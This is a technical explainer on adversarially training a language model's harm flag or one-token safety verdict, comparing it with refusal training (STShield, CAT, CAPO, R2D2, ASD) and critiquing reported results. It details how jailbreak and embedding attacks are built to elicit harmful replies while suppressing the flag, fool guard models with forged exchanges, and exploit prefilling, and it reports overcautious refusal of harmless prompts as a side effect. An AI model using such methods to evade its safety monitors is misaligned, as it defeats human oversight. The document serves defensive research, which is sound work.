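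Penalising only the maximum matches the provider's rule, but the gradient then comes from one position at a time, so the search may lower the flag there while it rises elsewhere. A sum of hinges handles this well because every position in K above the threshold contributes to the gradient, and the sum reaches zero exactly when all of them are at or below the threshold.

K also has to include positions where the flag would normally appear. With a minimum offset of 16 tokens, the model is never trained to raise the flag earlier than that, and an affirmative opening may be no longer. If an attack penalised the flag only during the opening, its suppression loss would be very low from the first round because the flag was unlikely to appear there anyway.

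The flag should also be harder to suppress at later positions, where the model can draw on the harmful text, which the attack leaves unchanged, as well as on the perturbed request. In ordinary flag training, Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that when the flag loss covers every position from the first token of the reply, the model has to rely heavily on the request, and the flag becomes more likely even in refusals. They kept the loss on all positions because it gave better results than a loss on the sampled position alone, and saw the minimum offset as a possible remedy for the side effect. Under attack, the offset may also help by pushing the model to base the flag on text the attacker has not changed.

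### Why a silenced flag may still go off later

The inner step measures everything on a text, v, that the developer supplies. It computes the probability of the opening and the probability of the flag if the model had written v up to that point. In a real conversation the model writes its own reply, which soon departs from v, and words that the attack never covered may trigger the flag. The perturbed request still influences every later token, so some suppression may carry over, but the search has not optimised for it.

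The reply can also stop being harmful. *FLRT* (2024), a study of automated attacks, calls the forced opening a proxy for the behaviour the attacker wants. Models with strong safety training, such as Llama 2 and Phi-3, often corrected themselves after an affirmative opening, so an attack could fail even with a loss near zero. One cause was that the search kept finding prompts that stated part of the target text, which the model then repeated. This lowered the loss without making the model more likely to continue with a harmful reply.

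The exact wording of the target response also affects how well an attack works. A model may be much more likely to begin a given answer with "Here" than with "Sure", so optimizing the attack to produce "Sure" uses effort that could have gone toward making the model comply. *FLRT* replaces the fixed opening with text from a copy of the model that has been altered to produce toxic answers, and trains the attack to make the original model imitate that copy.

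Xhonneux and colleagues already come close to this in their training data. They generated the harmful continuations with the refusal-ablation attack, so the text should resemble a jailbroken model's output more closely than a short generic opening would, which makes it a better choice for v.

An attack that fails in free generation is still useful for training, because the developer supplies the harmful answer v in the outer step too. The model therefore always has harmful text to flag, even if it would have changed course and refused when writing freely. But a developer who counts low attack losses as successful attacks will overestimate how often the flag fails. To measure this more accurately, the developer can let the model write a full reply to the perturbed request, check whether the reply is harmful, and record the flag's highest probability over the whole reply. This is too slow to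 do at every update, but doing it occasionally will show whether the inner step is finding real failures.

### The outer step

When the search ends, the developer keeps the perturbation it found, δ*, and changes the weights instead. The natural outer loss has the same parts as ordinary flag training, with the perturbed request in place of the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{outer}} = \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{after}}(u+\delta^*) - \gamma \sum_{k=k_0}^{i} \log p_\theta(R \mid u+\delta^*,\, v_{<k})$$

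The last term raises the flag's probability where the attack has just lowered it. As in ordinary flag training, no term trains the model to refuse.

For the middle term, the developer must choose which request to give the frozen reference model. If it gets the perturbed request, training leaves the model's compliance under attack roughly unchanged. If it gets the clean request, the term also pulls the model back towards what it would have written without the perturbation.

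The benign term needs more care than before, because if only harmful requests carry perturbations during training, the model can lower its loss by raising the flag whenever the embeddings match no real word, without judging the answer. Users who type ordinary words would not notice. The developer would see excellent results against embedding attacks, but the flag would be no better at catching attacks made of real text.

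An obvious precaution is to perturb some harmless requests too and train the model not to flag them. The model then has to rely on a request's content, because the presence of a perturbation no longer indicates whether to flag it. A stricter version optimises these perturbations to *raise* the flag, so that training also corrects the worst false alarms.

*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) measures this side effect for text attacks on a guard, a separate model that judges whether text is harmful. The attacks append a forged exchange to harmful material so that the guard judges the forgery instead. Adversarial training reduced the share of attacked items that the guard cleared from 69.4% to between 0.7% and 1.4%. But the trained guard also flagged 0.7% of harmless texts that carried a harmless forged exchange, up from 0.2%. This increase is small enough for most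 providers to accept, since few honest users will imitate the format of an attack, but it reflects the kind of shortcut one would expect, and it appeared even though the attacks consisted of real text. In one of two training runs, the guard also flagged 2.75 percentage points more of a set of difficult harmless requests, exceeding the two-point limit.

The main version of that method takes its training target from a clean copy of the text, while a simpler version uses fixed labels of 0 or 1. A developer could similarly train the flag's probability on the perturbed request to match its probability on the original request, with the same answer in both cases. This undoes the attack without raising the flag's probability above its original level, which should help with false alarms. However, if the flag was too weak on the original request, it stays too weak.

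### The training loop

Put together, one version of the procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of harmful requests, each with a harmful answer, and a batch of ordinary conversations.
2. Freeze the weights and give each harmful request a small random perturbation.
3. Improve the perturbation by projected gradient descent for a fixed number of rounds, with the joint attack loss in place of the jailbreak loss. In each round, run the model on the perturbed request followed by the harmful answer, and read off the probability of the opening and of the flag at every position in K.
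4. Draw a flag position i, insert the flag into the harmful answer, and compute the flag loss and the after-flag loss on the perturbed request. Compute both on some unperturbed harmful requests as well, so that the flag keeps working on plain ones.
5. Compute the benign loss on the ordinary conversations, some of them with perturbations of their own.
6. Update the weights, or the LoRA module, once on the weighted sum. Discard the perturbations and return to step 1.

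Ten rounds of search add ten forward and ten backward passes for each attacked example. Without attacks, flag training needs one forward and one backward pass per example, plus a forward pass through the frozen copy. The attacked examples therefore take up most of the computing time, so the developer can save a lot of it by attacking only part of each batch.

The threshold needs to be recalibrated after training. Training on hard attacks may raise the flag's probability on all text, including harmless text, and a developer could get the same result without that training by lowering the old model's threshold. Comparing the two models fairly means setting both to the same false positive rate and then counting the attacks each one fails to flag.

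### Keeping the attacks new

The loop discards its perturbations after a single update. A developer could instead collect a large bank of attacks once and train on it for as long as necessary. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) tried something close to this against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The defence is a learned annotation, called an overlay, and the attacks came from GCG, which took minutes to produce each one. An overlay trained on a bank of these attacks learned to block them, but new attacks still worked. Over several rounds of attack and training, the success rate of new attacks fell to 28% at best and then rose again.

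The AI model Claude Fable 5.1 proposed the remedy, which was to train against a continuous attacker instead. After 300 training steps, which took about three hours on eight high-end GPUs, GCG broke 7 of 50 test items (14%, with a 95% interval from 7% to 26%) with the same limit of 500 search steps. The sample was small and the test involved injected instructions, not a safety signal, but the result suggests that an attack that takes little enough compute to rerun at every update may be more useful in training than a realistic one that is too slow to refresh.

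*LocalAlign* (2026), another defence against prompt injection, avoids searching over tokens, which it estimates would make training take more than 10,000 times as much computation. It keeps the input unchanged, generates wrong responses that are close to the correct one, and trains the model to distinguish them from it. This approach is less suited to a flag, because the correct output is a single token and has no range of nearly correct versions to generate.

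*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) uses a language model as the attacker and trains it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for attacks that succeed. Because an attacker rewarded only for success can keep rewriting one attack that works, the method also rewards diversity. It keeps an archive of successful strategies and a small dictionary of the elements they share, and adds a new strategy only if the current dictionary explains it poorly.

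Searches for embedding attacks can also keep producing similar attacks, even though these attacks have no strategies in this sense. Random starting points help somewhat. The developer can also vary the objective between examples by changing the target answer, the weight on suppressing the flag, and the set of positions. A low weight gives attacks with strong compliance and a flag just under the threshold, while a high weight gives attacks that suppress the flag further. Training on both should leave fewer gaps than training on a single intermediate weight, though it adds more settings to tune.

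Another way to save computation is to skip the search for an adversarial input. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) found that attacks on refusal training share the mechanism of removing one direction in the model's activations, which the team call the refusal feature. The inner step can therefore remove that feature directly, and the outer step trains the model to refuse anyway. This would work for a flag only if a comparable direction controlled it. The refusal direction is an unreliable substitute, since removing it from Llama 3.2 3B left the red flag working. On that model, an inner step that ablated refusal would often make the model comply but would produce few examples in which the flag is missing.

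## What did training a one-token verdict on such attacks achieve?

Wang and colleagues trained STShield, whose verdict is a single "safe" or "harm" token, against attacks on that token from the start. The training attack is meant to produce a compliant reply that ends in "safe". After this training, the measured success of most test attacks fell sharply on two open models. However, the same rule labelled replies during training and scored most of the tests, and no test attack was designed to change the verdict.

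### One training update

The training data consists of 1,000 ordinary prompts and the 100 harmful requests that Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) collected in *JailbreakBench*. For an ordinary prompt x with reply y, the model learns to write the reply and then "safe":

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nor}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_\theta(\text{safe} \mid x, y)$$

For a harmful request u, the inner step searches for a perturbation δ of the embeddings that makes an affirmative reply ŷ likely, with "safe" after it:

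$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(\delta) = -\log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid u+\delta) - \log p_\theta(\text{safe} \mid u+\delta, \hat{y})$$

The model then writes its own reply z to the perturbed request, and a judge G labels that reply "harm" or "safe". The outer step trains the model on the reply and the label together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = -\log p_\theta(z \mid u+\delta^*) - \log p_\theta\big(G(z) \mid u+\delta^*, z\big)$$

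The search runs for eight rounds with a step size of 0.001. Training fits a rank-16 LoRA module in 1,000 updates with a batch size of one, all on a single GPU.

If "safe" and "harm" are the only likely tokens after the reply, the attack loss is the joint objective with the complement penalty and a weight of 1. Assuming the system picks the likelier of the two tokens, the penalty's fading gradient matters less here than it does for the flag, because the attack only has to push the probability of "harm" below one half, and at one half the gradient still has half its full strength.

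Labelling the model's own reply has two advantages over supplying a harmful answer. The developer needs only harmful requests, and the label still fits the reply when the attack fails, because a refusal is labelled "safe". The disadvantage is that the model has to write a whole reply for every attacked example.

However, the inner step searches for attacks that make "safe" likely after ŷ, while the outer step corrects the verdict after a different text, z. If ŷ is only an opening sentence, the model may already tend to write "harm" by the end of a full reply, which leaves the update little to correct. Wang and colleagues do not report how often their attack produced a harmful reply with a "safe" verdict, so it is unclear how many updates fixed a real failure.

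### Training on the harmful reply itself

When the attack succeeds, z is a harmful answer, and the first term of the adversarial loss has the side effect of making the model more likely to give that answer to the same perturbed request. When the attack fails, this term strengthens a refusal. Which effect is larger depends on how often the inner attack succeeds. A 100-token reply contributes 100 token losses and the verdict contributes one, although the losses on the reply tokens are fairly small because the model already assigned them high probability.

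Flag training instead compares the model with a frozen copy, which keeps its behaviour roughly the same. STShield could avoid the problem more simply by excluding the reply from the loss when the label is "harm" and training only on the verdict token.

The results make it hard to tell whether the side effect did any damage. The tests count an attack as blocked if the model refuses or if the verdict stops the reply, and they do not separate the two. The retrained model might comply more often than before, with the verdict stopping those replies, or it might refuse more often and hardly need the verdict.

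### Results on Vicuna and Llama 2

The main tests used Vicuna-13B and the chat version of Llama-2-7B, both from 2023, and 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published with GCG. Two of the five attacks, AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter, are language models trained to write suffixes for harmful requests. AmpleGCG's suffixes are strings of odd tokens, while AdvPrompter's are readable. TAP is a more systematic version of PAIR that explores a tree of rewritten requests, and LLM-Fuzzer mutates jailbreak templates that people wrote.

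The figures are percentages of requests whose final output contained no stock refusal phrase. Llama Guard is a separate language model from Meta, used here to filter the replies.

| Model and attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Llama Guard | STShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, AmpleGCG | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| Vicuna-13B, AdvPrompter | 100 | 98 | 98 | 34 |
| Vicuna-13B, PAIR | 36 | 44 | 38 | 18 |
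| Vicuna-13B, TAP | 28 | 30 | 58 | 22 |
| Vicuna-13B, LLM-Fuzzer | 78 | 66 | 62 | 28 |
| Llama-2-7B, AmpleGCG | 100 | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Llama-2-7B, AdvPrompter | 98 | 98 | 96 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B, PAIR | 18 | 18 | 38 | 2 |
| Llama-2-7B, TAP | 18 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama-2-7B, LLM-Fuzzer | 6 | 18 | 0 | 10 |

The drop is large for both suffix attacks on both models. It is less certain for the other attacks because, with 50 requests, a single request changes the success rate by two percentage points. On Vicuna, PAIR's successes fell from 18 requests to 9, and the 95% interval for the lower rate is about 10% to 31%. TAP's fell from 14 to 11, which could easily be chance, as could LLM-Fuzzer's rise from 3 to 5 on Llama 2. AdvPrompter had no successes, but that is compatible with a true success rate of up to 7%.

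Self-Reminder, a much simpler defence that adds a sentence to the prompt telling the model to answer responsibly, came close to the verdict token on some attacks. On Vicuna, it left the attack success rate at 28% for PAIR, 24% for TAP and 30% for LLM-Fuzzer. It did nothing against the two suffix attacks, where the verdict token clearly helped.

### Where the baselines came from

The test protocol comes from *Bag of Tricks* (Xu, Liu and Liu, 2024), which ran seven attacks against six defences. All 70 figures in STShield's table for the undefended models and those six defences match the earlier benchmark, so they are almost certainly taken from it rather than from new runs. Only the Llama Guard and STShield figures are new.

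The Llama Guard column suggests how much the use of different runs might matter. A filter on the output can only turn successful attacks into failures, yet with Llama Guard, PAIR's success rate on Llama 2 rose from 18% to 38%, and TAP's on Vicuna rose from 28% to 58%. These increases of 20 and 30 points must therefore come from rerunning the attack or from some change in the set-up. STShield's improvement against PAIR on Vicuna is 18 points, which is smaller than either increase. Its improvements against AmpleGCG, at 70 and 88 points, are well beyond that kind of variation.

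Wang and colleagues cite the embedding-based method of Xhonneux and colleagues for the adversarial training column, but Xu and colleagues describe fine-tuning on adversarial examples from token-level and prompt-level attacks. So the table does not compare verdicts and refusals as training targets under the same inner attack, and it provides little evidence about which target is better.

STShield's table omits two of the benchmark's attacks, GCG and AutoDAN. AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, would have been a useful addition because it reached a 100% success rate on undefended Vicuna and 50% on Llama 2.

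### A judge that looks for refusal phrases

The judge that labelled replies during training searched for refusal phrases and labelled a reply "harm" if it found none, without assessing whether the content was harmful. The main tests counted successes the same way. The list of phrases that Xu and colleagues published includes obvious refusals such as "I cannot", but also "illegal", "never" and "is not". If STShield used that list, the judge would have labelled a detailed harmful answer "safe" if it contained the word "never", and would have labelled nonsense "harm" if it contained none of the listed phrases.

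Chao and colleagues checked a similar rule against the majority view of three experts on 300 prompts and responses. The rule matched the experts' view 56.0% of the time, compared with 90.3% for GPT-4. The rule missed only 9.1% of the jailbreaks but counted 64.2% of the other responses as jailbreaks.

For the suffix attacks the error is large. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 score the same attacks on the undefended models:

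| Model and attack | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, AmpleGCG | 100% | 18% |
| Vicuna-13B, AdvPrompter | 100% | 44% |
| Llama-2-7B, AmpleGCG | 100% | 50% |
| Llama-2-7B, AdvPrompter | 98% | 20% |

On undefended Vicuna, all 50 AmpleGCG replies lacked a refusal phrase, but GPT-4 judged only nine harmful. With STShield, 15 replies got through. On this count alone, those 15 could include every harmful reply or none. The Llama 2 result is more convincing, because GPT-4 judged 25 undefended replies harmful and only six replies got through with STShield. Unless the retrained model's replies were very different, the defence must have stopped most of the harmful ones.

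The phrase rule also makes the comparison with Llama Guard unfair. Llama Guard let through every AmpleGCG reply on Vicuna, and the rule counts each one as a miss. But if four fifths of those replies were harmless, a good filter should have let those through. STShield had the advantage of learning from the same rule. Llama Guard was also a weak baseline. It missed 60.9% of the jailbreaks in Chao and colleagues' comparison, while its successor, Llama Guard 2, missed 10.9%.

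A smaller test used GPT-4 instead of the phrase rule to judge the replies to 315 harmful requests in Bengali. Successes fell from 19 without a defence to 2 with STShield, compared with 14 with Llama Guard. This is probably the best evidence that the verdict responds to harmful content, although translating a request does nothing to hide it from the verdict. On 1,000 jailbreak prompts that people wrote and shared online, successes counted by the phrase rule fell from 45 to 24.

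### The cost to ordinary users

On MT-Bench, which scores answers to general questions out of 10, Vicuna's score fell from 6.54 to 6.24 and Llama 2's from 6.26 to 6.08. Wang and colleagues call this loss the method's main limitation and suggest training on more varied conversations.

The test for false alarms used 805 harmless prompts from AlpacaEval. The share of replies without a refusal phrase rose slightly, from 89.69% to 91.43%. A verdict that can only block replies cannot raise that share, so the training must also have changed what the model wrote. At most 69 of the 805 prompts caused false alarms, and the true number may be lower because some of those 69 replies may just happen to contain a refusal phrase.

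AlpacaEval's prompts are also easy cases, far from anything harmful. JailbreakBench pairs each of its harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. In one pair, the harmful request asks for a business model for a fake charity, and the harmless one asks for a description of businesses that have misused charitable donations. STShield's tests do not include such harmless requests, which would show whether the verdict depends on harm or only on the topic.

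The verdict takes almost no time. The model has already stored its intermediate results for the prompt and the reply, so it needs only one more step. Average response times rose from 1.85 to 1.88 seconds on the human-written jailbreaks and from 1.73 to 1.75 seconds on AlpacaEval, compared with 1.93 and 1.78 seconds for Llama Guard. These figures don't measure how much longer a user waits for the first words of a reply.

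### What the ablation removed

Wang and colleagues also trained the model after removing one of the two losses at a time. Without the loss on ordinary prompts, no attack succeeded, but the model didn't answer any harmless prompts either. The judge had labeled replies "safe" only if they contained a refusal phrase, so without the ordinary conversations, the model had no examples of harmless answers to teach it that some compliance is fine.

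Without the adversarial loss, the results were the same as with no defence, and Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is necessary for robustness. But the adversarial loss is the only part of the training that contains the label "harm". Without it, the model is trained only to write "safe", whether or not it is under attack. Because the ablation removed the attacks and all the positive examples together, it cannot show how much the attacks contributed.

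Two other versions would separate these effects. The first would train on harmful replies labelled "harm" without perturbations, as basic flag training does. The second would keep the perturbations but use them only to elicit an affirmative reply. If the full method beat the first version but only matched the second, then training with perturbations would help, but using them to suppress the signal would add no further benefit.

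Another oddity is that, without the adversarial loss, all three results equal those of the undefended model to the second decimal place, including the 89.69% on AlpacaEval. A verdict that is always "safe" explains why nothing was blocked, but not why fine-tuning on 1,000 conversations left the count of refusal phrases unchanged.

### Attacks on the verdict

Wang and colleagues call their five main attacks adaptive, to distinguish them from fixed prompts. The attacks adapt to the request or the model, but judging by the settings Xu and colleagues describe, none has an objective that includes the verdict. For AmpleGCG, the benchmark used suffix generators that AmpleGCG's creators had released for the original Vicuna and Llama 2. Using these suffixes tests whether an attack on the undefended model still works, and Chao and colleagues point out that this gives only a lower bound on the worst-case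 success rate.

PAIR and TAP come closest to testing whether an attack can defeat the verdict, because both rewrite a request in response to the target's output. If they received the stock refusal after a "harm" verdict, they could keep trying until a reply passed. On Vicuna, STShield helped least against TAP. On Llama 2, however, both attacks' success rates fell to 2%, so there is no consistent sign that feedback lets attacks defeat the verdict.

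The most direct test would have been for the developer to run the training attack again on the finished model, with new starting points and many more than eight rounds, and count the harmful replies that end in "safe". A low count would be the first direct evidence that the training had closed the gap it targeted, though even a high count would not prove that a user could get the same result by typing ordinary text.

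A later survey of jailbreak defences by six members of the STShield team does not fill this gap. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) classes STShield as a tuning-based method and leaves it out of the table of guardrails, which it defines as external mechanisms. The survey's benchmark does report the share of attacks that the guardrail itself lets through separately from the share that succeed overall. Reporting both for STShield would show how much of the protection comes from the verdict and how much from refusals.

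The survey also covers attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation, which the STShield tests leave out. One such attack, X-Teaming, succeeded on 96% of requests against undefended Vicuna-13B, and on 97% when Llama Guard checked the replies. A one-token verdict on each reply might do better, since the model can use the whole conversation when it writes the token, but STShield's training included no harmful multi-turn examples.

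## How does this differ from training a model to refuse under attack?

Output-level adversarial training searches for attacks much as flag training does, except that the attack has no signal to suppress. The outer step then trains the model to refuse the attacked request. A refusal changes far more of the model's output than a flag does, but it doesn't depend on anyone monitoring the output.

### From text attacks to embedding attacks

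*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defence), which trains a model against real text from GCG. Generating one GCG attack took about 20 minutes on a model of seven billion parameters, so R2D2 reuses and improves a pool of 180 attacks. At each update, it draws eight attacks, runs five more GCG steps on each against the current weights, and trains on the results. Every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

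For an attacked request x̂ with harmful target ŷ and a fixed refusal y, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R2D2}} = -\log\big(1 - p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x})\big) - \log p_\theta(y \mid \hat{x}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}}$$

The loss has three terms. The "away" loss lowers the probability of the harmful reply, the "toward" loss raises the probability of the refusal, and the third term is ordinary training on harmless conversations. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% against the 7B chat version of Llama 2. The gains were smaller against PAIR and TAP, which reword the request instead of adding odd tokens. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training might need several different kinds of attack.

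Xhonneux and colleagues replaced GCG with embedding attacks in their 2024 method, continuous adversarial training (CAT). With δ* as the perturbation that the attack finds, and x′ and y′ as an ordinary prompt and reply, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta^*) + \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta^*) - \log p_\theta(y' \mid x')$$

The refusal y is always "Sorry, I can't do that." Like the log form of the suppression penalty, the away term has no minimum, so the team added a cut-off beyond which the away and toward terms get a thousandth of their usual weight. They also tried R2D2's away loss, which has the complement form, but couldn't find a model that was both robust and useful, possibly because the gradient of that form is tiny when the harmful reply as a whole is already improbable, even if the model is still likely to comply with different wording.

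A variant called CAPO works with preferences. It measures how much more the trained model favours the refusal over the harmful reply than the original model did:

$$h = \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta^*)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta^*)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\hat{y} \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

Training pushes h to a fixed margin, 1/(2β), and no further. This keeps the model close enough to the original that CAPO doesn't need ordinary conversations in its training data. The reference model gets the clean request because giving it the attacked request made training unstable.

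The tests covered five models with two to seven billion parameters. The attack columns show the percentage of 40 harmful requests on which the attack succeeded, so each request accounts for 2.5 points. The last column shows the percentage of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 100 |
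| Gemma, CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| Gemma, CAPO | 17.5 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 20 | 0 | 7.5 | 64 |
| Llama-2-7B, original | 42.5 | 0 | 10 | 97.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
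| Zephyr-7B, original | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 72.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 |

(The paper's text gives different PAIR figures for Zephyr, 10% with CAT and 40% with R2D2, but R2D2 does worse either way.)

Embedding training worked against GCG's text attacks on every model. Against PAIR's attacks, CAT made no difference on Phi-3-Mini and little on Mistral, while CAPO stopped them almost completely. In a control experiment, CAPO without any perturbation did not make Gemma more robust, which supports the idea that the attacks matter. STShield's ablation had no such control.

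The harmless requests were commands in the same style as HarmBench's harmful ones, and the R2D2 model refused more than half of them. It would not respond to "Tell me a story" but did respond to a polite version. Polite wording also got it to answer harmful requests, so the model had partly learned to refuse requests phrased as commands. Standard benchmarks missed this because they usually leave out the chat template, the markers that show a chat model whose turn it is, and the model had learned to refuse with those markers present. On Zephyr, CAT lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test run without the template, by less than four points, but it lowered the MT-Bench score, measured with the template, from 7.28 to 5.51 out of 10.

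### Attacks on hidden activations

The search can also perturb the model's activations instead of its input. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed activations at four layers, only at the prompt's positions, to make a harmful reply likely. Earlier attacks on activations were untargeted, meaning they pushed the model away from the right answer without aiming at a particular wrong one. The team expected perturbing activations to affect more abstract features than changing the input would.

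They added this attack to refusal training and embedding attacks. On Llama 3 8B, PAIR then succeeded 3.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% after refusal training alone. Prefilling succeeded 6.8% of the time, compared with 13.5% after refusal training alone and 48.8% on the original model. The true rates may be lower, because the team estimated that in some cases most of the successes the automatic judge counted were false. On Llama 2, their method used about 36 times fewer GPU hours than R2D2. The ratio was more than 700 when they counted passes through the model instead.

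### Learning to recover from an unsafe continuation

When a model is trained on a fixed refusal, the loss depends only on its predictions within that refusal and, through the away term, within one harmful reply. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) proves that this leaves the model's behaviour after other openings undetermined. Two models can have the same training loss and almost the same chance of refusing from the start, while one always switches to a refusal after a compliant opening and the other never does. The away term doesn't prevent this, because the model can shift probability from the penalised word to another word that continues the harmful answer. The proof assumes that predictions at different positions can vary independently. In a real network they share weights, so training on one opening may help with others, but this isn't guaranteed.

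Adversarial self-distillation (ASD) trains the model under attack to match the predictions of an unattacked copy of itself, rather than a fixed refusal. The attacked model, called the student, writes its own reply. The frozen copy, called the teacher, receives the original request without the attack and predicts each next token of the student's reply. On replies that a judge rates as harmful, training reduces the KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's predictions at every position. This divergence weights each possible next token by the student's probability, so it is largest where the student favours a token that the teacher would avoid. Because the teacher's prompt contains no attack, the tokens it prefers often lead back to a refusal, even in the middle of a harmful answer. A second term, the benign anchor, keeps the student's predictions close to the teacher's on ordinary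 prompts.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also prove a bound on recovery. Let r(w) be the probability that a model eventually refuses after an opening w, and K(w) the total divergence between the student's and the teacher's continuations from there. Then

$$|r_{\text{student}}(w) - r_{\text{teacher}}(w)| \le \sqrt{K(w)/2}$$

If K is 0.02, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.1. But K adds up over the whole continuation, so an average of 0.02 per token over 100 tokens gives a K of 2 and a bound of 1, which any two probabilities satisfy. The bound also doesn't help if the teacher would not recover.

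The main tests used 100 requests from JailbreakBench. The table counts a request as broken if any of five attacks succeeded on it. Some of the attacks were allowed up to about 1,000 attempts. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered. These prompts, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process, resemble harmful ones. DAT (distributional adversarial training) is a recent method that trains refusals on a wider range of generated requests.

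| Model and training | Requests broken | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 44% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASD | 14% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT then ASD | 1% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 100% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, latent adversarial training | 96% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 47% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, ASD | 8% | 44.0% |

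ASD had the lowest attack success rate of the single methods on both models. But its training pool contained the same types of attack as the test, so the result mostly shows how well ASD handles new requests rather than new types of attack. The comparison with DAT also depends heavily on the PAIR attack, which succeeded on 35% of requests against the DAT version of Qwen in these tests but on none in DAT's own tests.

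### How much of the output changes

In refusal training, any attack that makes the model likely to give a harmful reply exposes a failure that training can correct. When the model is trained to raise a flag instead, the attack must also suppress the flag to expose a failure. The size of the corrections differs between the two kinds of training.

For example, suppose the original model opens its reply with "Sure" with probability 0.99 and "Sorry" with probability 0.01, and refusal training swaps the two. The divergence between the original and new distributions is 0.98 × ln 99, or about 4.5 nats, at the first token alone, and the rest of the reply changes as well. Raising a flag's probability from zero to a threshold of 0.01, with the other tokens keeping their proportions, gives a divergence of only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. But flag training continues past the threshold, and at a flag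 probability of 0.99 the divergence at that position is 4.6 nats, about the same as for the refusal. Flag training still changes the model less overall because the after-flag term keeps the rest of the reply close to the original.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues measured how much each training method changed Qwen's average log-probability per token on a fixed set of texts. DAT raised the log-probability of its own stock refusal by 4.0 nats but lowered that of other, equally good refusals by 45.5. In 100,000 replies to harmful requests, the DAT model produced 268 distinct texts, and one of them made up 99.66% of the replies. ASD raised the log-probability of generic refusals by 0.75 nats, and its model produced almost 100,000 distinct replies. So refusal training doesn't have to cause a large shift, and much of DAT's shift comes from training on one sentence.

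However, a smaller shift did not prevent refusals of harmless requests. On Qwen, ASD refused more of XSTest's prompts than DAT did, and its refusal rate on prompts with an innocent double meaning rose from 8% to 68%. In *CHASE* (2026), a defender trained against an attacker that was itself trained with reinforcement learning similarly refused more than 70% of harmless prompts that used figurative language or framed a request as a game or story. Many jailbreaks use the same framings, so some of the robustness may come from refusing the framing itself.

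Flag training can also teach a model to treat harmless content as harmful, for example by flagging a harmless story. The damage depends on what the provider does with the flag. The provider can run a stronger check on a flagged reply before blocking it, so the user still gets the full answer if the flag was wrong, whereas a model that refuses by mistake leaves no answer to release.

### After a prefilled opening

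The difference is clearest under prefilling, where a refusal-trained model has to reverse a reply that has already begun to comply, while a flag-trained model only has to mark it. Xhonneux and colleagues compared the two on Llama 3.2 3B, using the same data for both and settings that left the models about equally useful. The refusal-trained model, CAT, did significantly worse than the red flag against prefilling and refusal ablation. The flag could also be read on the prefilled words, which is how a provider would use it but gives it more chances to succeed. The flag model had no adversarial training, so the result supports training a flag instead of a refusal but doesn't measure what adversarial training would add to the flag.

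ASD also tries to make models able to refuse after they have begun to answer. In its prefilling test, the models continued from the first tokens of compliant answers, with no other attack. On Qwen, the DAT model had stopped refusing directly by eight prefilled tokens, while the ASD model still refused a substantial share of requests. But the DAT model seldom complied either. It mostly stopped early or repeated meaningless text, so ASD's advantage was largely that its safe replies were coherent.

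The result did not carry over to Llama 3. After eight prefilled tokens, both methods complied 9% of the time, and DAT gave explicit refusals more often than ASD (16% compared with 6%). A model can be trained to recover from an unsafe opening, but success on one of two models is weak evidence that this method does it reliably.

### Strictness and measurement

A developer has to train a model again to make its refusal training stricter, whereas a provider can adjust a flag's threshold without retraining. In CAPO, a smaller β or a larger perturbation limit makes the model more robust but less useful, and Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma to map this trade-off.

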